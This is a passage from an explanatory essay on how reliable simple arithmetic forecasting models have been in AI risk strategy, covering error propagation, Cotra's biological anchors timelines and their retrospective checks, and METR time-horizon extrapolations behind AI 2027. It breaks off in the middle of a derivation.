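# How reliable back-of-envelope models have been in AI risk strategy

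## What these models are and how errors pass through them

A back-of-envelope model is an estimate made with simple arithmetic from a few guessed or roughly measured numbers. Physicists call it a Fermi estimate, after Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper during the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and used the distance they travelled to estimate the bomb's yield at about 10 kilotons. The accepted figure is now 21 kilotons. People who plan for advanced AI use these models to estimate when AI will match human researchers, how fast it would improve after that, and how likely a catastrophe is. Some models are a few lines of arithmetic, while others are simulations with dozens of inputs. In both cases, someone has to choose the parameters, which are the numbers the model needs to produce an answer.

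Forecasters have no past arrivals of human-level AI to count, as an insurer counts house fires, and the experts disagree. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes one of the most detailed of these models, makes a modest case for modelling in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It concedes that only some of the model's parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". But it argues that a written model exposes reasoning that would otherwise stay in the forecaster's head, and lets critics change a guess they dislike and see how the results change.

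People use these models' answers to make decisions. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* argues that the sooner AI can automate science, the more it matters to work now on making the change go well, so a forecast date helps to set research priorities. Forecasts also bear on grants. Ajeya Cotra was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, when she wrote the 2020 forecast that Karnofsky summarises. Politicians read this work too. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario.

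By late 2026, people were using these models in current policy debates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027, and called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development. Weeks later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Within two days, forecasters ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

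### Three structures

Many of these models work out a crossing date: the year in which a growing quantity reaches a required level. In Cotra's forecast, as Karnofsky explains it, the cost of training a sufficiently capable AI falls while the sum that companies can spend rises, and the forecast date is the point where the two meet. If R is the required level, N the level now and g the factor by which the quantity grows each year, then

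years = log(required level ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth), or t = log(R/N) / log(g).

Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times the current level. The wait is three years if growth is tenfold a year and 6.3 years if it is threefold. Setting the requirement ten times too high delays the estimated date by one year in the fast case and 2.1 years in the slow one, no matter how far off the target is. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait, so it shifts the date most when the target is far off.

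The quantity that grows in these models is often effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. Forecasters count computing power in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a simple example in which each year's new methods need half the computing power to reach the same performance, so effective compute doubles every 12 months even without more chips. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This input is well measured by this field's standards, but over ten years it compounds to a gain of about 340-fold at the slow end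 of the interval, 20,000-fold at the median and 100 million-fold at the fast end.

Other forecasts extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential. A forecaster can't then use a single value of g and has to choose the shape of the curve as well as its slope.

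Models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of research to far exceeding human ability, rest on a feedback loop instead: output raises the rate of further output. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build theirs from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input. Call algorithmic efficiency A. The total elasticity E of new improvements with respect to A is

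total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability), or E = a + b × c.

The direct effect, a, represents whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The product b × c represents the new feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. If E is constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power E − 1. When E is above 1, growth speeds up even with no extra researchers or chips. When E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when E is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero.

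Whether the model predicts accelerating or slowing growth therefore depends on whether the estimate of E is above or below 1. If A grows a thousandfold, the growth rate doubles when E is 1.1 and halves when E is 0.9. In their September 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues found that acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9% and rising. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two, and few forecasters would claim to know their inputs that precisely.

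Estimates of catastrophe usually take the form of a chain of multiplied probabilities, or risk decomposition:

probability of catastrophe = probability of the first step × probability of the second, given the first × … , or P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Some of these models estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, where each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is the best-known example. With six steps at 80% each, the product is 26%. Raising every step to 90% makes it 53%, and lowering every step to 70% makes it 12%, so two people who agree fairly closely about every step can still reach very different overall estimates.

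### How errors combine

When a model multiplies five inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the error in the product depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If they are, some overestimates cancel some underestimates. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the typical sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the product is typically off by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five inputs are wrong in the same direction, the product is typically off by a factor of 3^5, or 243.

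Fermi estimates have a good reputation because errors in their inputs tend to cancel out. AI forecasters cannot count on this, because one person with one general view of AI often picks all the inputs, which can push the errors in the same direction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) warns that modellers who expect or want a particular answer tend to reach it.

How much an error matters depends on the model's structure. When a model estimates the date a quantity will reach some level, even a large error in that level may move the date by only a few years. If the quantity triples every year, a 12-fold error moves the date by a little over two years, and a 243-fold error moves it by five. In a feedback loop near its threshold, a small error can change the result greatly. In a chain of probabilities, the true probability of a step estimated at 80% can be far lower,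 but it can be at most a quarter higher, since no probability exceeds one.

### Four sources of error

Wrong inputs are the easiest errors to fix. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The Automated Coder is the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The date moved partly because Kokotajlo changed two parameters. He cut the doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon required for the milestone from three years of human work to one. On a plain exponential curve with four-month doublings, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

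If a model's equation is wrong, better inputs won't fix it. Forecasters often treat algorithmic gains as separate factors that multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computing power, but the measured saving from all of them together was 7.9-fold. The researchers also compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, and found that its advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. Some of the apparently steady yearly progress in algorithms may therefore be a by-product of growing computing power. A forecaster who projects the two separately will overestimate progress if the growth in computing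 power slows.

Even careful people leave factors out. Ord and colleagues cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without counting heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Checking the model against known physics might have revealed the Los Alamos team's omission, but not Kelvin's. AI forecasters face both kinds of omission. The AI Futures Project initially left the computing power needed for experiments out of its AI 2027 timelines model, and when it added this factor, the median case moved back by about a year.

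The last source of error is a vaguely defined target, which better data cannot fix. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave very different answers to two questions that sound almost alike. Their median was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation fully. The Automated Coder is defined more tightly, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does.

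Because of these possible flaws, a model's output is only a conditional probability: the chance of the event if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that disaster follows when it is, the real risk is about one in a million. Estimates of AI risk are rarely so tiny, which makes them less fragile in this respect. The chance of a flawed model, on the other hand, is far above one in a thousand. Someone who gives a model even odds of being sound should take half of the final answer from what they would believe without it.

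### Ways to test a model

Sensitivity analysis means changing one or more parameters within their plausible range to see how much the answer changes. Changing them one at a time shows which parameter matters most. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying every uncertain parameter at once, and the equations too. Its most telling example is the US government's model of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site, which had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. One parameter, the time water needs to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which made the rest of the model irrelevant. There is reason to suspect large AI simulations of the same weakness.

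In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from a range of possible values and runs the model, producing a spread of answers. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a hypothetical example to show how misleading a single best guess can be. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising around a star, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so the probability that a galaxy of 100 billion stars has no intelligent life is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Sampling the factors instead gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

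Sampling covers only the ranges and equations that the modeller supplies. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by that date had been under 4% even in their most aggressive distribution. They could not tell whether the error came from the model's parameters or its structure, and they presented several simple extrapolations alongside the simulation.

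A backcast runs a model backwards, or from an earlier start date, to see whether it reproduces the known past. If effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, it doubles ten times in the seven years from 2019, a gain of about 1,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell about 700-fold by 2026. That is a good match, given that the published interval for the doubling time implies gains from 59-fold to about 400,000-fold. The check is weaker than it looks, because part of the period overlaps with the data behind the estimate and GPT-2 is small by current standards.

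### What "reliable" means

A model can be reliable in the sense that its main forecast is accurate, meaning that the event happens near the forecast date or about as often as the stated probability implies. It can also be reliable in the sense that each of its numbers and equations is sound. A model with unsound inputs can still produce an accurate forecast if its errors happen to cancel, but then there is little reason to trust its next one.

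The remaining sense is usefulness for a decision. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features at the precision the task requires, as Newton's mechanics does for most purposes despite being wrong. The waiting-period estimates may meet that standard. Amodei argued that slowing AI down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days. The actual delay would have to be nearly three times their estimate to reach even one year. Lifland's similar result adds less support than it seems to, because both calculations depend on the same model.

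## Finding the input that sets the date: timelines based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known crossing-date model in AI. Cotra asked when a company could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power that would take, so she based her estimates on biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain does. Her median date was about 2050.

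Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check Cotra's forecast date yet. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. There are now six years of data to compare with Cotra's inputs. Most of them held up well, and the one she had studied least did worst.

### How the report works

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. She used six anchors, each tying the requirement to a quantity in nature, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

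| Anchor | Basis for the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Training a brain-sized model on tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, on tasks of up to several days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, on tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
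| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was adequate.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took about a third of that. Cotra thought AI would learn much less efficiently than a child, so she raised the figure by several orders of magnitude, but still gave the anchor little weight. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

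The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. As Karnofsky explains, Cotra assumed a model ten times the size of a human brain, in case digital brains turn out to be less efficient. Such a model would do 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and its training requirement is

FLOP needed = FLOP per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts.

For illustration, 10¹⁵ attempts lasting one second each would take 10³¹ FLOP. If each lasted a day, or about 10⁵ seconds, the total would be 10³⁶. The assumed task length can therefore change the requirement by five orders of magnitude, so the estimate depends heavily on whether long tasks break down into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence could produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. The report's technical reviewers considered its treatment of task length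 the most contentious part.

The rest of the model estimates how fast the industry closes the gap. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. After that, it would grow with the economy at 3% a year. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing power needed about every two to three years.

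Together, these inputs gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median near 2050. Summaries of the report differ slightly. Karnofsky, who defends it as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it, gives about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100, and Alexander uses a median of 2053. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 and her probability for 2036 to about 35%. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and had come to think training on short tasks was more likely to be enough.

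### The model in a few lines of arithmetic

GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range of requirements lies near 10³⁵, so the gap in 2020 was about 12 orders of magnitude. According to Alexander, Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate the gap closes in

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years.

The measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, which closes the same gap in 11.7 years. An error of a factor of 100 in the requirement moves the date by only 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one.

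Growth in Cotra's actual model slows over time. From 2025, spending only doubles every two years, so effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. Once spending reaches its cap, in about 2042, that growth drops to about 1.8-fold a year. With these three stages, the gap closes in 2053, close to the report's median. The match is partly luck, because Cotra spread the requirement over a very wide range instead of fixing it at 10³⁵.

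In this staged version, an error of two orders of magnitude moves the date by about eight years. A difference of five orders of magnitude, as between one-second and day-long attempts, moves it by about 17 years, from 2053 to 2036. Alexander argues that the choice of anchor did not matter very much. That is true if the anchors are wrong by a factor of 100, but people disagreed about them by far more. One forecaster kept Cotra's other inputs but used much lower requirements, and got a median of about 2030.

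### Assumed and measured growth

Alexander's retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who took measured values from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power, money and algorithms behind AI. Of the four inputs the report card covers, Cotra came close on two, the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing, so she roughly predicted the data centre boom. She left out a third, the length of training runs. Companies trained their largest models for longer each year, which added to the growth in computing power. She badly underestimated the fourth, algorithmic progress, assuming gains of about 30% a year when Epoch AI's figure is about 200%.

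Cotra assumed that computing power and algorithms combined would improve 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing 1.3-fold. Because these rates multiply, this implies she expected physical computing power to grow about 2.8-fold a year. It actually grew 3.6-fold, which coincidentally matches her combined figure.

| Inputs | Physical computing power, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Years to close the gap | Date |
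|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as Cotra assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only computing power corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the input for algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. In the staged version, which is closer to Cotra's own, that correction alone moves the date from 2053 to 2035. Crox's rerun of a later model by Tom Davidson, with all the measured inputs, gives 2030.

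The 30% figure was based on little evidence. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six open-source models from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 1/44 as many FLOP as AlexNet, so the computing power required had halved about every 16 months. As a check, they cited commercial software that solved a class of optimisation problems, where solving time had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, but did not examine it in detail and relied on a colleague's summary, which put halving times at 13 to 36 months.

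A 16-month halving time is a gain of 68% a year. Cotra used her judgment to lower that rate. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built yet, and that such an AI might need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. Alexander quotes her as saying that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the figure and in which direction, and that she had spent the least time on this one of the model's four main components.

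The adjustment explains less than half of the error. If Cotra had used the 68% unadjusted, the toy version would have closed the gap in 18 years instead of 21.6. With the measured rate and her other inputs unchanged, the gap closes in 13. The remaining five years come from the study itself, and Alexander blames the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. The problem was probably that the study compared six models at one low, fixed level of accuracy, not that it used image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a halving time of about nine months in the same field, close to the rate for language models.

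Cotra's own warnings in 2020 were not a reliable guide to which inputs would prove wrong. She named hardware prices as the forecast most likely to be knowably mistaken, since she had not read the industry's technical reports or interviewed any hardware experts, but that forecast has held up well. Asking more people did not necessarily help either. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest among specialists and experienced forecasters, estimated several of the same inputs. With their figures for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. Spending made the largest difference, and their estimates of it were far too low. They expected the most expensive training run in 2024 to cost less than GPT-4 had already cost to train in 2022.

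### The critics and the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He didn't believe that the computation done by brains or evolution is useful for estimating what an AI needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent, much as no amount of steady improvement would have let someone build an aeroplane in 1900.

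Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks of hours to days, sits near the average, and dropping all the others barely changes the result. A critic who replied to him in 2026 argued that averaging helps when several sound methods give noisy answers, but can't fix a method unconnected to what it is meant to estimate. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent, and the critic saw its inclusion as a reason to distrust the other anchors too. This is a fair reply, because even if the average is stable without the less plausible anchors, the one that remains could still be wrong.

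GPT-4's training used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the raw lifetime figure, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. That counts against the raw figure, though not against the much higher one that Cotra used. Alexander also considers the short-task anchor refuted, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not proved transformative. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the anchor concerns the length of the tasks in training. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, which is about as short as a task can be, yet they can do work that takes people hours. Karnofsky anticipated this with his essay-writing example, and it suggests that the computing requirement may be lower than Cotra's central figure. If so, she made a large error in the requirement as well as in the algorithmic input.

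On new methods, Alexander sides mostly with Cotra. He sees two breaks in the trends. The first, around 2010, was in the size of training runs, and Cotra had already accounted for it. The second came around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computation before answering (test-time compute). He thinks this second break was too small to have caused the model's error. His critic replied that it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but AI kept improving quickly even though GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4.

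A good deal of evidence supports the critic. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes GPT-5 as part of a broader trend in which the training compute of leading models grew more slowly than expected. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress from about the time companies began using more test-time compute and more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. One of its four metrics shows no acceleration. It comes from a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for.

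Computing power still matters with the new methods, contrary to what Yudkowsky's stronger claim would imply. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute both use a lot of it, and a defender of Cotra noted that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs. Yudkowsky had more success with a simpler argument about the date. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he reasoned, people would find better ones sooner, so the true date was probably earlier than Cotra's either way. Alexander agrees that this was basically right.

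The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that the report, for all its detail, rested on one assumption, that Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computing) would continue. Alexander never quite understood the objection, since any forecast has background assumptions, and he notes that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But nostalgebraist was right about the model as Cotra built it. If the price of computing stops falling in 2025, the staged version's date slips from 2053 to about 2079. With algorithmic progress at its measured rate, the same change delays the date by only about two years, from 2035 to 2037. Moore's law mattered so much in the report because Cotra expected such slow algorithmic progress. In an aside that turned out to be the better criticism, nostalgebraist also questioned the algorithmic forecast because it rested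 on one image-recognition paper and Cotra had admitted studying the subject least.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a distribution for the requirement but single values for inputs such as the halving times of computing prices and algorithmic efficiency. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Her results support his criticism that the model was overconfident, since she gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median forecast.

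Using distributions for the inputs would have helped, but perhaps not enough. If Cotra had let the algorithmic halving time vary over the 13 to 36 months in the research she cited, the toy version's gap would have closed in 17 to 22 years, a wide enough range to show that the input was important. At the measured rate, the gap closes in 13 years. To include that result, she would have needed a wider range than any in her sources, and a reason to think that six image models might be a poor guide.

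### How solid the correction is

The corrected forecast assumes that the new figure for algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, is better than the old one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, Dario Amodei's explicit guess of fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly rate that researchers derived from the falling price of using open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only Epoch AI's figure comes from measuring how much computing power models need to reach a fixed level of performance.

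Epoch AI's figure is also very uncertain. The interval in *Algorithmic progress in language models* widened from roughly 5 to 14 months in the preprint to about 2 to 22 months in the published version, even though the confidence level fell from 95% to 90%. The wider interval corresponds to progress of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. With physical computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, the toy version's date could then fall anywhere from 2025 to 2037. The year 2025 has already passed without a transformative AI. Even the slow end of the range is faster than the 1.3-fold a year that Cotra assumed, so the direction of the correction seems right, though its size remains uncertain.

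Small-scale experiments give a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs and training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is much closer to the image-recognition study's figure than to Epoch AI's estimate. Combined with the measured growth in physical computing power, it would put the toy version's date in 2034.

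The choice between 1.9-fold and 3-fold depends partly on which models matter. Patel and Han's largest training run was more than 10,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from almost anything. They also point out that much research on model design aims to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit small experiments cannot measure. If their split between data and design holds at larger scales, progress could stall when good text runs out, unless artificial text can replace it. They did not test that, and said they had no particular reason to expect a stall.

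Many algorithms also work better at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the transformer with an older design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A design might save 10% of the computing power in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A researcher who tests it only at the smaller size will consider it minor, while one who compares models of different sizes and years may credit algorithms with a gain that depended on the extra computing power. Davidson guesses that AI companies avoid most of this distortion by measuring their progress every few months, since scale changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data because outsiders can't check this.

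Scale dependence becomes a problem for Cotra's type of model only if growth in computing power slows, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on computing is growing faster than that at the leading companies, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's page of recent findings. If physical computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year from 2025 while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the toy version's date moves back by about a year. If algorithmic progress also slows, the delay is longer.

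In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data on the pretraining loss of the company's models, which could in principle help to settle the matter (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki argues that this is the key measure of progress in AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, was among the first to analyse the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

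Loss falls when a company uses more computing power as well as when it finds better algorithms, and the record doesn't separate the two, so the faster decline doesn't show that algorithmic progress sped up sevenfold. Rough arithmetic also suggests that the period before the break was unusual. If each tenfold gain in effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount, and OpenAI's effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year until February 2026, it would now have to be growing about 20-million-fold a year. It is more plausible that it is growing about 10.7-fold a year now and grew only about 1.4-fold a year before.

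That fits what outsiders know about OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and says the METR analysis should have included it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. He also relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion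 that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what now makes AI capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Broader measures show a different pattern. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compared companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

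This suggests that a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress is an average over uneven jumps by a few companies. The jumps may even out over a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, so the average can still give a reasonable date. But current forecasts concern the next two or three years, when one company's change of method can matter more than the trend. Forecasters can't tell how much of the progress at OpenAI or Anthropic comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs until the companies publish the computing power used for each point on their loss curves.

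## Testing the shape of the curve: timelines based on the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasts for the next two or three years need a measure that someone can update every few months, and since 2025 the usual one has been METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon of leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In April 2025, a month after the paper's first version, the AI Futures Project used the paper's data in the timelines model for AI 2027, a scenario in which a company automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year.

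Like Cotra's model, the AI 2027 model calculates when a growing quantity will cross a threshold, in this case the time horizon. Cotra's date depended mostly on how fast effective compute grows, while the AI 2027 date depended mostly on how quickly the time horizon's growth speeds up. METR's 11 data points were too few to show that acceleration.

### How the April 2025 model works

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimates a horizon by running an AI model about eight times on each task and fitting a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time people needed. The same curve gives the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR first published its estimates, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

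The AI Futures Project extrapolated the 80% horizon to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, roughly an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people do. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each guessed what horizon this would take. Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland guessed ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, these are 250 and 20,000 hours, or about 10 and 16.3 doublings from a horizon of 15 minutes.

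The forecasters put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and roughly 40% to a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave the rest to growth that slows down. They used Monte Carlo sampling for most of the inputs.

They then added a research speed-up to every curve. They estimated that AI tools were already making research about 1.1 times as fast, and that this factor would rise as AI approached the superhuman coder. Each day therefore produced slightly more than a day's worth of progress, and that progress slightly raised the speed for the next day. This made even the "exponential" case superexponential.

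Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a longer method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. It then adds the time needed for AI's time horizon to reach about half a month of work, and the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as the ability to handle much larger software projects. With the median guesses, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the gaps another 24.5.

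The two methods gave median dates of 2027 to 2028, but Kokotajlo has explained that the team first set the scenario's date from his own median. That median rested on more general arguments and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling moved it to 2028, but by then it was too late to rewrite the story. For the scenario, the model was mainly a check that 2027 was plausible.

### A curve that reaches infinity

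The AI Futures Project described its superexponential curve in words and gave no equation. The computational physicist and pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T0 and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The doublings last T0, T0(1 − a), T0(1 − a)² and so on, so n of them take

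t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a.

Solving for n and substituting it into H = H0 × 2ⁿ, where H0 is the starting horizon, gives

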